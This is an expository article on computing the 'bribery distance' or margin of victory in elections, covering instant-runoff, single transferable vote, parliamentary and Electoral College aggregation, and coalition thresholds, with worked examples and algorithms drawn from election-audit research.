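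Checking a result may not require computing the distance. According to *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023), when the reported maximin winner beats every rival head-to-head, auditors only have to confirm that each of those leads is real.

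## Instant-runoff elections: why the final count misleads

Under the pairwise rules, an official can quickly get a lower bound on the bribery distance from the winner's head-to-head leads. This doesn't work under instant-runoff voting (IRV), because a candidate who would comfortably beat every rival head-to-head may have too few first-place votes to survive the early rounds. The gap between the final two candidates in the last round is the published figure that looks most like a measure of closeness. The last-round margin is half of that gap, rounded up.

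Changing as many ballots as the last-round margin is always enough to unseat the winner. The briber takes ballots that count for the winner in the final round and puts the runner-up in the winner's place on each of them. No other candidate's total changes while those two remain in the count. Either the winner drops out early, or the two meet in the final round and the runner-up at least ties. The bribery distance is therefore never larger than the last-round margin, but it can be much smaller.

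### Three ballots instead of seventeen

Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, give an example with 86 voters and four candidates.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, C, B, D |
| 21 | B, C, A, D |
| 10 | C, A, B, D |
| 10 | C, A, D |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |

D drops out first, and D's five ballots pass to B. C, now last with 20 votes, drops out next, and all 20 ballots pass to A. In the final round A beats B by 60 to 26. The gap is 34 votes, so the last-round margin is 17.

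A briber needs to change only three ballots, by having three of the five voters who rank D first put C second instead of B.

| Candidates left | Original count | After three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four | A 40, B 21, C 20, D 5 | A 40, B 21, C 20, D 5 |
| Three | A 40, B 26, C 20 | A 40, B 23, C 23 |
| Two | A 60, B 26 | C 46, A 40 |

D still drops out first, but now only two of D's ballots go to B and three to C, so B and C tie. If B loses the tie-break, all 23 of B's ballots pass to C, who beats A. The briber changed no ballot that counted for A in any round.

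C was the strongest opponent, beating A by 46 to 40, B by 60 to 26 and D by 81 to 5 head to head. A won the original count only because C was eliminated when six votes behind B. Moving three ballots from B to C closes that gap and creates a tie, which Magrino and colleagues let the briber decide. If the tie went against C, the briber would need a fourth ballot.

### Close early rounds in Balmain and New York

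The Greens won the seat of Balmain, in inner Sydney, in the 2011 New South Wales state election. The count sheet in the NSW Electoral Commission's *2011 State General Election* (2011) gives these totals for the last three candidates.

| Party | Three candidates left | Two candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 15,293 | 16,664 |
| Greens | 14,584 | 19,141 |
| Labor | 14,379 | – |

The Greens won the final round by 2,477 votes, so the last-round margin was half that, rounded up to 1,239. One round earlier they had been second, 709 votes behind the Liberals and only 205 ahead of Labor. When Labor was eliminated, 4,557 of its ballots went to the Greens and 1,371 to the Liberals, while the other 8,451 gave no preference between the two.

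If 103 Greens voters had voted Labor instead, the Greens would have dropped out in third place and Labor would have won. The Tally Room's *Balmain* reports a separate count between Labor and the Liberals, which Labor led by 19,392 to 16,850. Extra Labor votes could only have increased that lead. So the bribery distance was at most 103, about a twelfth of the last-round margin.

*Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, by Blom and colleagues, also uses Balmain as an example but gives an upper limit of 388. That calculation compares the Greens' 14,584 votes with 13,809 for Labor. The count sheet shows that 13,809 was Labor's total two counts earlier, before it gained another 570 votes from minor candidates. The limit of 388 is still valid, but it makes the election look safer than it was.

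In Balmain the winner nearly dropped out early. In the 86-ballot election A is never close to dropping out, but A beats B in the final round and would lose to C. The "Winner Elimination Upper Bound", which David Cary proposed in 2011, misses this weakness because it considers only the smallest number of votes that must change to eliminate the winner in any round. In the 86-ballot election it gives 12, because with three candidates left the briber has to move two of A's votes to B and ten to C, but the true distance is 3.

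A close early round doesn't always make the bribery distance small. In New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, the official count with three candidates left was 354,657 votes for Eric Adams, 266,932 for Kathryn Garcia and 254,728 for Maya Wiley (*Simpler Than You Think*, 2026). Wiley was eliminated, 12,204 votes behind Garcia, and Adams then beat Garcia by 7,197 votes.

Wiley's survival would probably have helped Adams. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) analyses the final poll by the firm Data for Progress, in which Adams beat Wiley by 54% to 46% but trailed Garcia by 48% to 52%. *Simpler Than You Think* calculates that Wiley could have won only with extra ballots equal to 8.2% of those cast, or roughly 77,000, while Garcia needed 0.8%. The result was easiest to change in the final round, so the last-round margin of 3,599 is a fair guide to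 how close this election was.

### Why even one bribe can be hard to find

Magrino and colleagues conjectured that computing the bribery distance under IRV is NP-complete. Xia confirmed this by proving that even testing whether a single bribe can change the winner is NP-complete.

As with ranked pairs, the proof starts from the problem of deciding whether one extra voter can make a chosen candidate *c* win. Bartholdi and Orlin showed in 1991 that this problem is NP-complete for IRV. Suppose the election already has 99 voters, at least one of whom ranks *c* first. Xia inserts a new candidate *d* immediately below *c* on all 99 ballots and adds 100 ballots that rank *d* first, so *d* wins with 100 of the 199 first places.

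A successful bribe has to take one of those first places away, leaving *d* with 99 and the other candidates with 100. Candidate *d* still reaches the final round, where an opponent needs all 100 of the other ballots to win. Only *c* can get them, because if *c* drops out earlier, at least one ballot passes from *c* to *d* and *d* wins. The bribed ballot must therefore keep *c* in the count until every other original candidate has been eliminated, as the extra voter's ballot had to do in the original election.

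The result places no limit on the number of candidates, and a large number makes the search long. Four candidates can drop out in 24 different orders, and 11 candidates in about 40 million. For 36 candidates, the number of orders has 42 digits.

### Searching backwards from the last survivor

For any order of elimination, a computer can calculate the fewest ballots that would have to change to produce it. A crude way to find the bribery distance is to do this for every order in which a different candidate wins, and take the smallest number. There are 18 such orders with four candidates and about 36 million with 11. Magrino and colleagues avoid most of this work with a method called branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of orders at once. Blom and colleagues later made the method much faster.

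The search builds each elimination order backwards, starting with the winner, then adding the candidate who loses the final round, then the one who drops out before that. In the 86-ballot election, "D, B, A, C" means that D drops out first, then B, then A, and C wins. The ending "A, C" stands for every order in which C beats A in the final round.

Working backwards is useful because the totals in any round depend only on which candidates remain, not on the order in which the others left. To test the ending "A, B", in which B beats A, the computer deletes C and D from every ballot. A then leads by 60 to 26, so both complete orders with that ending require at least 17 changed ballots. The ending "A, C" requires none in the final round, because C already leads A by 46 to 40.

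For longer endings, the calculation uses a linear program, a standard method for making a sum as small as possible while keeping other sums within stated limits. It first groups ballots that would count for the same candidate in every round. For example, if candidates drop out in the order A, B, C, a ballot ranking B, A, C and one ranking B, C both count for B until B drops out, and then for C. With four candidates, the 64 full or partial rankings fall into only 15 groups for any one order.

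Let $n_S$ be the number of original ballots of type $S$, $m_S$ the number changed from that type to something else, and $q_S$ the number changed into it. The new election then has

$$y_S = n_S + q_S - m_S$$

ballots of type $S$. The program finds the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_S q_S, \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_S q_S = \sum_S m_S.$$

The equation on the right keeps the number of ballots constant. The remaining conditions set the order of elimination. In each round, the candidate due to drop out must have no more votes than any other remaining candidate. A tie satisfies this condition, so ties are broken in the briber's favor.

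The search also tracks the smallest number of bribed voters known to change the winner, which starts at the last-round margin. At each step, it takes the unfinished ending that requires the fewest bribed voters and makes a new ending for each candidate who could be added to the front. It discards any ending that already requires at least as many bribed voters as the smallest known number. When a completed order requires fewer, that number becomes the new minimum. Once no endings remain, the minimum is the bribery distance.

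In the 86-ballot election, the search starts with a record of 17 changed ballots. Every ending in which D wins the final round requires at least 17 changes, so the search drops D as a possible winner. The three endings in which C wins the final round all start with a lower bound of 0. The search follows "A, C" and then "D, A, C" to the complete order "B, D, A, C", which requires 8 changes. Some steps later it reaches "D, B, A, C", which requires 3, and no ending left on the list could require fewer. Magrino and colleagues' method visits 23 endings here and solves 20 linear programs.

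Most of that effort goes into endings that look free and aren't. The older method ignores the candidates who have already left the count, so it doesn't ask whether they could have dropped out when the ending says they did. Blom and colleagues added a test for this. Suppose candidate $e$ has to drop out while $c$ is still in the count. Candidate $e$ never has fewer votes than his or her first places, $f(e)$. Candidate $c$ has at most the number of votes that would go to $c$ if only $e$ and the candidates in the ending were left. Call this number $\Delta$. If $f(e)$ is larger than $\Delta$, then $e$ can't drop out first without at least

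$$\left\lceil \frac{f(e) - \Delta}{2} \right\rceil$$

changed ballots, where the brackets mean rounding up. The search applies the test to every such pair of candidates and keeps the largest result.

For the ending "D, C", A has to drop out before D. A has 40 first places, and D has five votes when A, C and D are left, so this takes at least 18 changes. That is above the record of 17, so the search can discard the ending without solving a linear program. The table compares the lower bounds for several endings.

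| Ending | Older method | With the added test |
|---|---|---|
| B wins | 0 | 7 |
| C wins | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 0 | 10 |
| D, C | 0 | 18 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 |
| D, A, C | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 3 |

The newer search goes almost straight to the answer, from "C wins" to "A, C", "B, A, C" and "D, B, A, C". It visits nine endings and solves five linear programs. Every ending it leaves unexplored would require changing more than three ballots, which proves that changing two ballots could not have changed the winner.

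The same search can find how many voters would have to be bribed to elect a particular candidate, or any member of a chosen group, by considering only those candidates as possible survivors. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) uses this version to study whole parliaments.

*Risk-limiting Audits and Nonplurality Elections* gives upper and lower bounds on the distance, which are rougher than an exact figure but can be computed in polynomial time. According to Blom and colleagues, the lower bound equalled the exact distance in 18 of the 31 elections where the exact distance was known. The upper bound was usually within a few votes of it, but was far too high in two of the races where the final count was most misleading, Aspen's 2009 city council election and Pierce County's 2008 election for assessor.

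### Twenty-nine American elections

Blom and colleagues computed the exact distance for 29 IRV elections held in the United States between 2007 and 2014. In 26 of them, it equaled the last-round margin. The table lists the other three.

| Race | Candidates | Ballots | Bribery distance | Last-round margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen City Council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 35 | 162 |
| Pierce County Assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 1,111 | 3,650 |
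| Oakland City Council District 3, 2012 | 7 | 26,761 | 386 | 684 |

The 26 agreements include four races with only two candidates, where the two numbers can't differ. Eleven of the 29 races had at least seven candidates, and all three exceptions are among them. Blom and colleagues used the elections they could get data for, not a random sample, so the proportion of exceptions could differ elsewhere. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (2020), which describes an audit method piloted in San Francisco, similarly concludes that the true margin is "often, but not always" half the final gap.

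The closest of the 29 elections was for Pierce County assessor, where changing 0.36% of the ballots would have been enough to change the winner. Judged by its last-round margin of 1.17%, it would have been the fourth closest, behind the elections for mayor of San Leandro in 2010, Pierce County executive in 2008 and mayor of Oakland in 2010. In Aspen, changing 1.4% of the ballots would have been enough, compared with an estimate of 6.4% from the final round.

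The calculations took little time, even though the problem is NP-complete. The slowest of the 29, for the 2014 Oakland mayoral election, took about five seconds. With the older method, the calculations for that election and two others were still unfinished after 12 hours. In the Aspen council race, the added test cut the number of linear programs from 15,109 to 224.

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how long the search takes. Minneapolis had 36 candidates for mayor in 2013, but the newer method had to solve only two linear programs. The last-round margin was the correct answer there, and the search could discard nearly every alternative immediately. Aspen's election, with 11 candidates, took far more work. Blom and colleagues accept that some real election might be too hard for their method, but they had not found one.

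### Counting only added or deleted ballots

Blom and colleagues also computed the fewest ballots that would have to be added to change the winner, which matters when ballots have been lost. For cases where some people vote twice, they computed the fewest that would have to be deleted.

Both versions use the same search with small changes. The starting record is the whole final gap instead of half of it, because adding or deleting a ballot closes a gap by only one vote. The added test also no longer divides by two. The linear program allows ballots only to be added or only to be deleted, depending on the version, and no longer requires their total number to stay the same.

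In the 86-ballot election, changing the winner takes six ballots whether the attacker adds or deletes them, twice the bribery distance. Adding six ballots for C brings C level with B on 26, and if the tie-break eliminates B, C beats A by 52 to 40. An attacker who can only delete ballots may remove support that the challenger needs later. Deleting six of the ballots that count for B brings B and C level on 20, but those six voters preferred C to A, so the final round is a tie at 40 each and C has to win two tie-breaks.

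Blom and colleagues list how many ballots would have to be added to change the winner in 28 of their 29 races, all except Oakland's District 3. In each race, that number is either twice the bribery distance or one less than twice the distance. It equals the final gap in 26 of the races. The other two are Aspen's council election, which needed 70 added ballots when the final gap was 323, and the Pierce County assessor's race, which needed 2,221 when the final gap was 7,299.

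The deletion-only figures match the addition-only figures in all but two races. Changing the winner of Oakland's 2014 election for mayor took 20,402 added ballots but 18,283 deleted ones. San Francisco's 2007 election for mayor took 101,674 added ballots or 100,492 deleted ones. Deletion can take fewer ballots because removing one of the winner's ballots reduces the winner's lead over every rival at once, while a new ballot can help only one candidate at a time.

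### New York in 2021 and Alaska in 2024

*Simpler Than You Think* covers 106 newer single-winner contests: 54 Democratic primaries in New York City in 2021 and 52 elections in Alaska in 2024. It measures only how many ballots would have to be added to change the winner, as a percentage of those cast. If the pattern in the older elections holds, these figures should be roughly twice the bribery distance.

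In four of the New York contests, the closest challenger was not the official runner-up.

| City Council district | Extra ballots needed by the third-placed candidate | Extra ballots needed by the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 35.8% |
| 28 | 34.2% | 39.6% |
| 36 | 7.4% | 11.8% |
| 40 | 13.4% | More than 14% |

District 36 is the clearest case, because the election was fairly close and the gap in the final round overstated the winner's safety by more than half. In nearly all the other contests, the smallest change that would elect someone else was to add ballots that ranked only the runner-up. Such ballots don't change who is eliminated in the earlier rounds, so the number needed equals the final gap. The newer elections therefore support the finding from the older ones that the final gap usually measures the winner's safety accurately.

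The evidence is weaker for the most crowded contests. Finding the fewest new ballots each candidate would need to win took about two days with ten candidates, so for larger fields the program first removed candidates who couldn't affect the result if the number of new ballots stayed below a set limit. In District 26, which had 15 candidates, that limit was 8.5% of the ballots cast. No challenger could win within the limit there, or within the higher limits used in Districts 7 and 27. For these three districts, *Simpler Than You Think* gives only an upper bound on the number of ballots needed.

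Candidates further behind could sometimes win with fewer added ballots if some of those ballots ranked a rival first. In District 23, the candidate who finished fourth needed 27.0% more ballots if all of them ranked that candidate first, but only 20.3% if they were split between that candidate (18.1%) and the runner-up (2.2%). The runner-up's extra votes would eliminate the actual winner before the final round, and enough of the winner's ballots would then transfer to the fourth-placed candidate. This did not affect how close the election was, because the runner-up could have won with only 7.1% more ballots. Across all 106 contests, *Simpler Than You Think* found no case below 20% in which helping a rival reduced the number of ballots needed.

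## Changing who governs: districts, parliaments and multi-seat counts

Many voters care less about who represents their own district than about which party or coalition governs. The bribery distance of a parliamentary majority is the smallest number of votes, across all districts, that would have to change to remove that majority. It can be far smaller than the overall lead in votes suggests, because a briber can ignore safe seats. A party can even win more seats than its rival with fewer votes, as Labour did against the Conservatives in the United Kingdom in February 1974.

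### Adding up the cheapest seats

Suppose each district elects one member, a majority requires $T$ seats and the governing side holds $W$. The government loses its majority once it loses $W - T + 1$ seats. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* finds the bribery distance in every seat the government holds and adds up the $W - T + 1$ smallest. The sum is exact because changing a vote in one district has no effect in any other.

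Only some rivals matter in each seat. If two coalition partners both stand in a district, replacing one with the other doesn't weaken the government. If the aim is to give a particular party a majority, a seat only helps when that party's own candidate wins it. The calculation therefore needs the smallest number of changed votes that would elect someone from a chosen group of rivals.

The restricted distance can be much larger than the ordinary one. In an example IRV election, 55 voters list only *a*, 41 rank *b* then *c*, 25 rank *c* then *a*, and 15 list only *c*. Candidate *c* drops out with 40 votes, one behind *b*, and *a* beats *b* by 80 to 41. If one of *b*'s voters switches to *c*, then *b* drops out instead and *c* beats *a* by 81 to 55. Changing one ballot is enough to make *a* lose, but electing *b* takes ten changes. Five of *a*'s voters have to switch to *b* and five to *c*,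 which leaves *a* and *c* on 45 and *b* on 46. If *a* then loses the tie-break with *c*, *b* beats *c* by 46 to 45.

### New South Wales in 2015

The Liberal/National coalition won 54 of the 93 seats in the New South Wales Legislative Assembly in 2015. A majority takes 47, so the coalition would have had to lose eight seats to lose its majority. No district had both a Liberal and a National candidate, so the ordinary distances apply. These were the eight seats with the smallest distances.

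| Seat | Winner | Last-round margin | Bribery distance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Hills | Liberal | 189 | 189 | 189 |
| Lismore | National | 1,173 | 209 | 398 |
| Upper Hunter | National | 866 | 866 | 1,264 |
| Monaro | National | 1,122 | 1,122 | 2,386 |
| Coogee | Liberal | 1,243 | 1,243 | 3,629 |
| Tweed | National | 1,291 | 1,291 | 4,920 |
| Penrith | Liberal | 2,576 | 2,576 | 7,496 |
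| Holsworthy | Liberal | 2,902 | 2,902 | 10,398 |

Changing 10,398 votes would have produced a hung parliament. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* describes this as less than 0.1% of the votes, but it is about 0.23% of the 4.56 million votes the paper reports. (The abstract also refers to the Legislative Council, the state's upper house, but the data are for the Assembly.) The result was still much closer than the popular vote suggested. The coalition led the Labor parties by 46% to 34% on first preferences, so erasing that lead would have meant changing about 6% of the votes, more than 25 times as many.

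Adding up the last-round margins in the published final counts would instead give 11,362, which is 964 too many. Lismore accounts for the whole difference. The two measures also differed in Balina, Heffron, Maitland and Willoughby, but of those seats the coalition held only Willoughby, which was far too safe to affect the total.

Giving Labor a majority would have taken more votes. Labor and its rural wing, Country Labor, had 34 seats and needed 13 more. The 13 that required the fewest changed votes were the eight in the table, plus Goulburn and Oatley, held by the Liberals, and Ballina, Balmain and Newtown, held by the Greens. Winning all 13 would have taken 22,746 changed votes, or 0.5%. If Labor had been willing to govern with the Greens, it could have left them their three seats and won only the other ten, which would have taken 16,349 changed votes.

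The seat of Sydney shows why the restriction to chosen rivals is necessary. Unseating the winner there would have taken 2,864 changed votes, but electing Labor would have taken 5,583, because Labor was not the closest challenger. Using the smaller number would have put Sydney on Labor's list in place of Newtown, where Labor would have needed 3,536, and made the total 672 votes too low.

These totals all assume that someone picks the right districts. If 10,398 wrong votes had instead been spread evenly over the 93 seats, each seat would have had about 112. Even if all of them had hurt the coalition, it would not have lost a seat, because flipping the closest one, East Hills, would have taken 189.

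### When seats have different weights

In the US presidential election, the "seats" are states, which have different numbers of electors. A majority is 270 of the 538 electors. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes in the state. A briber therefore has to weigh the number of voters to bribe in each state against the number of electors it brings. Starting with the states that need the fewest bribes may take more bribes in total than necessary.

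This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses among items that each have a price and a weight. If state $i$ costs $p_i$ changed votes and has $w_i$ electors, the briber wants the smallest total price for which the weights add up to at least the number of electors required. The knapsack problem is NP-complete in general, but it is only difficult when the weights are very large numbers. For a few hundred electors, a computer can fill in a table. Let $c_i(e)$ be the lowest price of at least $e$ electors using only the first $i$ states. Then

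$$c_i(e) = \min\{\,c_{i-1}(e),\; p_i + c_{i-1}(\max(0,\, e - w_i))\,\}.$$

The two options are to leave state $i$ alone or to buy it. With 56 contests (the states, the District of Columbia and the five districts in Maine and Nebraska that choose their own electors) and 43 electors to remove, the table has about 2,400 entries. The method needs a small adjustment for Maine and Nebraska, where changing a vote in a district also affects the statewide result.

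Joe Biden won in 2020 by 306 electors to 232, so losing 37 would have left 269 each. Donald Trump won in 2024 by 312 to 226 (National Archives, *2024 Electoral College Results*), so he would have had to lose 43 for the same tie. The table gives the combination of states that requires the fewest bribed voters in each year. The challenger has to win each of those states by at least one vote. The 2020 leads come from official returns compiled by the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, and the 2024 leads from the same office's *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (2025).

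| Year and state | Electors | Winner's lead | Votes to change | Votes to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Arizona | 11 | 10,457 | 5,229 | 10,458 |
| 2020 Georgia | 16 | 11,779 | 5,890 | 11,780 |
| 2020 Wisconsin | 10 | 20,608 | 10,305 | 20,609 |
| **2020 total** | **37** | **42,844** | **21,424** | **42,847** |
| 2024 Wisconsin | 10 | 29,397 | 14,699 | 29,398 |
| 2024 Michigan | 15 | 80,103 | 40,052 | 80,104 |
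| 2024 Pennsylvania | 19 | 120,266 | 60,134 | 120,267 |
| **2024 total** | **44** | **229,766** | **114,885** | **229,769** |

The 2020 figures for Wisconsin appear to predate a partial recount, which moved the lead by fewer than 100 votes. The last column is about twice the one before it, because switching a vote closes a gap by twice as much as adding one. People who quote the combined 2020 lead of about 43,000 votes as the number that would have had to switch therefore overstate it by a factor of two.

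In 2020, Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would each have taken fewer changed votes to flip than any other contest Biden won, and together they happened to have exactly the 37 electors needed. Pennsylvania had 20 electors, but Biden led there by 3,458,229 votes to 3,377,674, according to Pennsylvania Elections' *2020 Presidential Election*. Flipping it would have taken 40,278 changed votes, nearly twice as many as the other three states together.

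In 2024, choosing the states that needed the fewest changed votes would not have given the smallest total. Georgia needed 2,583 fewer changed votes than Pennsylvania, but it has three fewer electors. Georgia, Wisconsin and Michigan together have 41 electors, two short of the 43 required. Adding Nevada would have brought the total to 135,307 changed votes, about 20,000 more than Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan needed.

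If the electors tie at 269, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, so a tie doesn't by itself elect the challenger. To win outright in 2020, Trump would have needed one elector more than a tie. The one requiring the fewest votes was in Nebraska's second congressional district, where The Green Papers' *2020 Presidential Election by State* puts Biden's lead at 22,091. Including that district raises the total to 32,470 changed votes, or 64,939 added ones. The 2024 count needs no such adjustment, because the 44 electors of Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania would have given Kamala Harris exactly 270.

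Elector totals and national vote leads are a poor guide to which election was closer. Trump won 312 electors in 2024, only six more than Biden's 306 in 2020, and led the national vote by about 2.3 million, compared with Biden's seven million. Yet the bribery distance was more than five times as large in 2024 as in 2020, when it was about 0.014% of the 155.4 million votes that Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2020* reports for the two main candidates.

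### Several winners from one count

Under the single transferable vote (STV), one district fills several seats, and the bribery distance is the smallest number of ballots that must change for at least one winner to lose a seat. This number is harder to compute than under IRV, but officials may need it urgently, as they did after Western Australia's 2013 Senate election, when 1,375 ballots went missing.

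A candidate wins a seat by reaching the quota, usually

$$Q = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{number of ballots}}{\text{number of seats} + 1} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

If a candidate has more votes than the quota, the surplus goes to other candidates. In the version of STV used in Scotland, each of that candidate's ballots moves to its next eligible candidate but keeps only a fraction of its value. This fraction, the transfer value, is the surplus divided by the candidate's total. When no remaining candidate has reached the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and those ballots move on at their current value.

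*Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,230 ballots, three seats and a quota of 308.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 400 | C, D |
| 350 | E |
| 250 | A |
| 120 | B, A, C |
| 110 | C, E, D |

C has 510 first preferences and takes the first seat with a surplus of 202, so each of C's ballots keeps a value of 202/510, or about 0.396. E already has a quota and can't receive more votes, so all 510 ballots pass to D, who now has about 202 votes. E takes the second seat. B then drops out, and B's 120 ballots go to A, who reaches 370 votes and takes the last seat.

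Changing 65 ballots is enough to give D the last seat, although D finishes 168 votes behind A and closing that gap directly would take about 84. If 65 of A's voters switch to B, A and B tie on 185. If A then loses the tie-break and drops out, D beats B to the last seat by 202 to 185. As under IRV, changing the result of an earlier round can take fewer ballots than closing the final gap.

The IRV search can work backwards because the totals in any round depend only on which candidates remain. Under STV, the totals also depend on how the others were elected or eliminated. If C had received another 120 full-value ballots before being elected, each of C's ballots would have kept a value of 0.511 instead of 0.396. The order of these events can also decide where a ballot goes. The 110 ballots ranking C, E, D skip E only because E reached the quota before C's surplus was transferred.

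The number of voters who would have to be bribed also depends on which version of STV is in use. *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) gives an example with 60 ballots, two seats and a quota of 21. The leading candidate has 26 votes, five over the quota, but 20 of those 26 ballots name nobody else. The paper's version of STV divides the surplus among only the six ballots that name another candidate, so each is worth 5/6 of a vote. The Scottish version divides it among all 26, so each is worth 5/26.

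Those six ballots go to a candidate with nine first preferences, whose nearest rival has ten. Under the 2017 version, the candidate then leads the rival by 14 to 10, avoids elimination and wins the second seat. Under the Scottish version, the lead is only 10.15 to 10. The same two candidates win under both versions, but moving one ballot to the rival would change the second winner under the Scottish version. Under the 2017 version, that would take three ballots, or two with a favourable tie-break.

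### Searching forwards for a lower bound

With $n$ candidates and $k$ seats, Blom and colleagues count $n!\binom{n}{k}$ possible outcomes, which differ in who wins or in the order in which candidates win or drop out. For ten candidates and four seats, that is about 762 million. Their search starts with the first round and extends each possible beginning one event at a time, where an event is a candidate either taking a seat or dropping out.

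At each step, the search calculates a lower bound on the number of ballots that would have to change for the count to begin that way. Like the IRV search, it drops any beginning that would require at least as many changes as the upper bound, the smallest number already known to change the winners. In the 1,230-ballot example, the upper bound is 65. Each of the five candidates could win a seat or drop out first, which gives ten possible first events. Nine of them would require changing 65 or more ballots, so the search follows only the original one, C taking a seat.

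The next event could involve any of the four remaining candidates. For A to drop out, A must have no more votes than B, which requires changing at least 65 ballots, half the gap between 250 and 120. For B to take a seat, B needs 188 more votes to get from 120 to 308. The search can discard both possibilities without further calculation.

The beginnings that follow the real count are the hardest to discard, because they don't yet require changing any ballots. The main improvement in 2025 was a test for these cases, which Blom and colleagues call the displacement bound. After C and E have taken their seats as before, some loser must still replace A for the result to change. A has 250 votes, and D can have at most about 202 while A is still in the count. Closing that gap requires changing at least 24 ballots, so 24 is a lower bound for any changed result that starts this way. The search continues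 from there and eventually proves that the exact answer is 65.

The 2025 method also tracks the value of ballots more precisely. If a ballot might have helped elect someone, the older method counted it as nothing in a candidate's minimum total and as a full vote in the maximum. The 2025 method calculates a range for the ballot's value instead. In the example, E's total when taking the second seat is between 350 and about 394, depending on whether the 110 ballots skip E, so E's transfer value must be between 0.12 and 0.22.

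When these quick tests don't settle the matter, the search runs an optimization program like the one for IRV. But a candidate's total $v$ and transfer value $t$ are now both unknown, and they have to satisfy

$$t\,v = v - Q.$$

Multiplying two unknowns makes the program nonlinear and much slower to solve. To keep it manageable, Blom and colleagues merge long runs of eliminated candidates into one and stop checking that each of them had the fewest votes. This allows some impossible counts, so the answer is still a valid lower bound, which may be too low but never too high.

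They tested the method on 230 contests: 24 from an earlier study, 200 Scottish council contests from 2022 and six Australian Senate contests. They allowed three hours for each run. The table gives some of the results.

| Contest | Candidates | Seats | Older lower bound | New lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollokshields (Glasgow) | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dublin West | 9 | 3 | 366 | 366 | 366 |
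| Springburn (Glasgow) | 10 | 3 | 400 | 528 | 528 |
| Meath | 15 | 5 | 648 | 854 | 1,113 |
| Northern Territory Senate, 2016 | 19 | 2 | 2,946 | 6,845 | 11,244 |
| Australian Capital Territory Senate, 2016 | 22 | 2 | 42 | 9,147 | 18,835 |
| Australian Capital Territory Senate, 2022 | 23 | 2 | 28 | 57 | 11,078 |

In 11 of the 24 older contests, the two bounds were equal, which gives the exact distance. In another 11, they were at most 12 ballots apart. Only Meath and the Glasgow ward of Shettleston had a substantial gap. In Pollokshields, changing three of the roughly 9,600 ballots would have changed who won a seat.

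The Senate results are more uneven. For the Australian Capital Territory in 2016, the new bound shows that errors in fewer than 9,147 ballots, about 3.6% of the total, could not have changed either winner. The older bound of 42 was practically useless. But for 2022 the true distance could be anywhere from 57 to 11,078, a range too wide to be of much use to an official. These figures assume the Scottish way of transferring surpluses, not the one the Senate uses, so they are useful for testing the method but not for certifying those elections.

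### Coalitions under proportional representation

In many parliaments, parties win seats in proportion to their votes and no party has a majority, so a briber may want to help a whole coalition. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for elections in which each voter supports one party. Parties below an electoral threshold get no seats, and the briber wants the coalition to have at least a given share of the votes for the other parties. The model treats vote shares as seat shares, so it ignores rounding and arrangements such as Germany's mix of local and national seats.

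When parties need a minimum share of the vote to win seats, moving a few votes can greatly change a coalition's share. In one of their examples, 75 voters choose among five parties and the threshold is 15%, or 12 votes. The coalition's three parties have 20, ten and no votes, and the two opposition parties have 25 and 20. The coalition's second party is below the threshold, so its ten votes don't count and the coalition has 20 of 65 votes, or 31%. Bribing two opposition voters to support that party would bring it up to the threshold and raise the coalition's share to 32 of 75, or 43%. Six more bribes, eight in all, would give the coalition 38 votes and a majority. If the second party stayed below the threshold, a majority would take nine bribes, which would move voters from the smaller opposition party to the coalition's largest. The smaller opposition party would then have only 11 votes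 and miss the threshold, leaving the coalition with 29 of the 54 votes that count.

Barr and colleagues prove that the cheapest bribes can be found in polynomial time when the price of a voter doesn't depend on how the vote changes. This holds with or without a threshold, and whether voters all have the same price or each has their own. It also holds if the briber wants one favoured party to have a certain share of the coalition's votes. The bribery distance, which counts every changed vote as one, is therefore easy to compute in this model, as is the smallest number of voters to add or remove.

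When the price of a bribe depends on how far the briber has to move a party up a voter's ranking, the difficulty of the problem depends on whether there is a threshold. Without one, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, because only the coalition's total matters and the briber can move each voter to whichever coalition party is cheapest. With one, the problem is NP-hard, because votes for a party that falls short of the threshold are wasted.

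The proof uses a version of the exact-cover puzzle in which each item belongs to three sets and each set has four items. With 12 items there are nine sets, and each set becomes a coalition party. All 24 voters support the same opposition party, and the threshold is four votes. Half of the voters are too expensive to bribe. Each of the other 12 stands for one item and is affordable only for the three parties whose sets contain that item.

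The coalition needs all 12 of those voters to reach half of the votes that count, and none of their votes can be wasted. Each party can afford to win over only four voters and needs all four to reach the threshold. The briber must therefore divide the 12 voters into three of these complete groups of four, which means finding three sets that together contain every item exactly once.

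## Committees and participatory budgets

When an election fills several places at once, as in an STV count, a small change in the votes may replace one winner or all of them, depending on the voting rule. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agency that funds research proposals according to experts' rankings. One expert realises that they ranked two neighbouring proposals in the wrong order. Correcting the mistake can replace at most one of the funded proposals under some voting rules, but all of them under others.

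Bredereck and colleagues use two measures to separate these cases. The robustness radius of an election is the smallest number of small changes that alters its result. The robustness level of a voting rule is the largest number of winners that one small change can replace in any election. For a committee of $k$ members, the level is between 1 and $k$.

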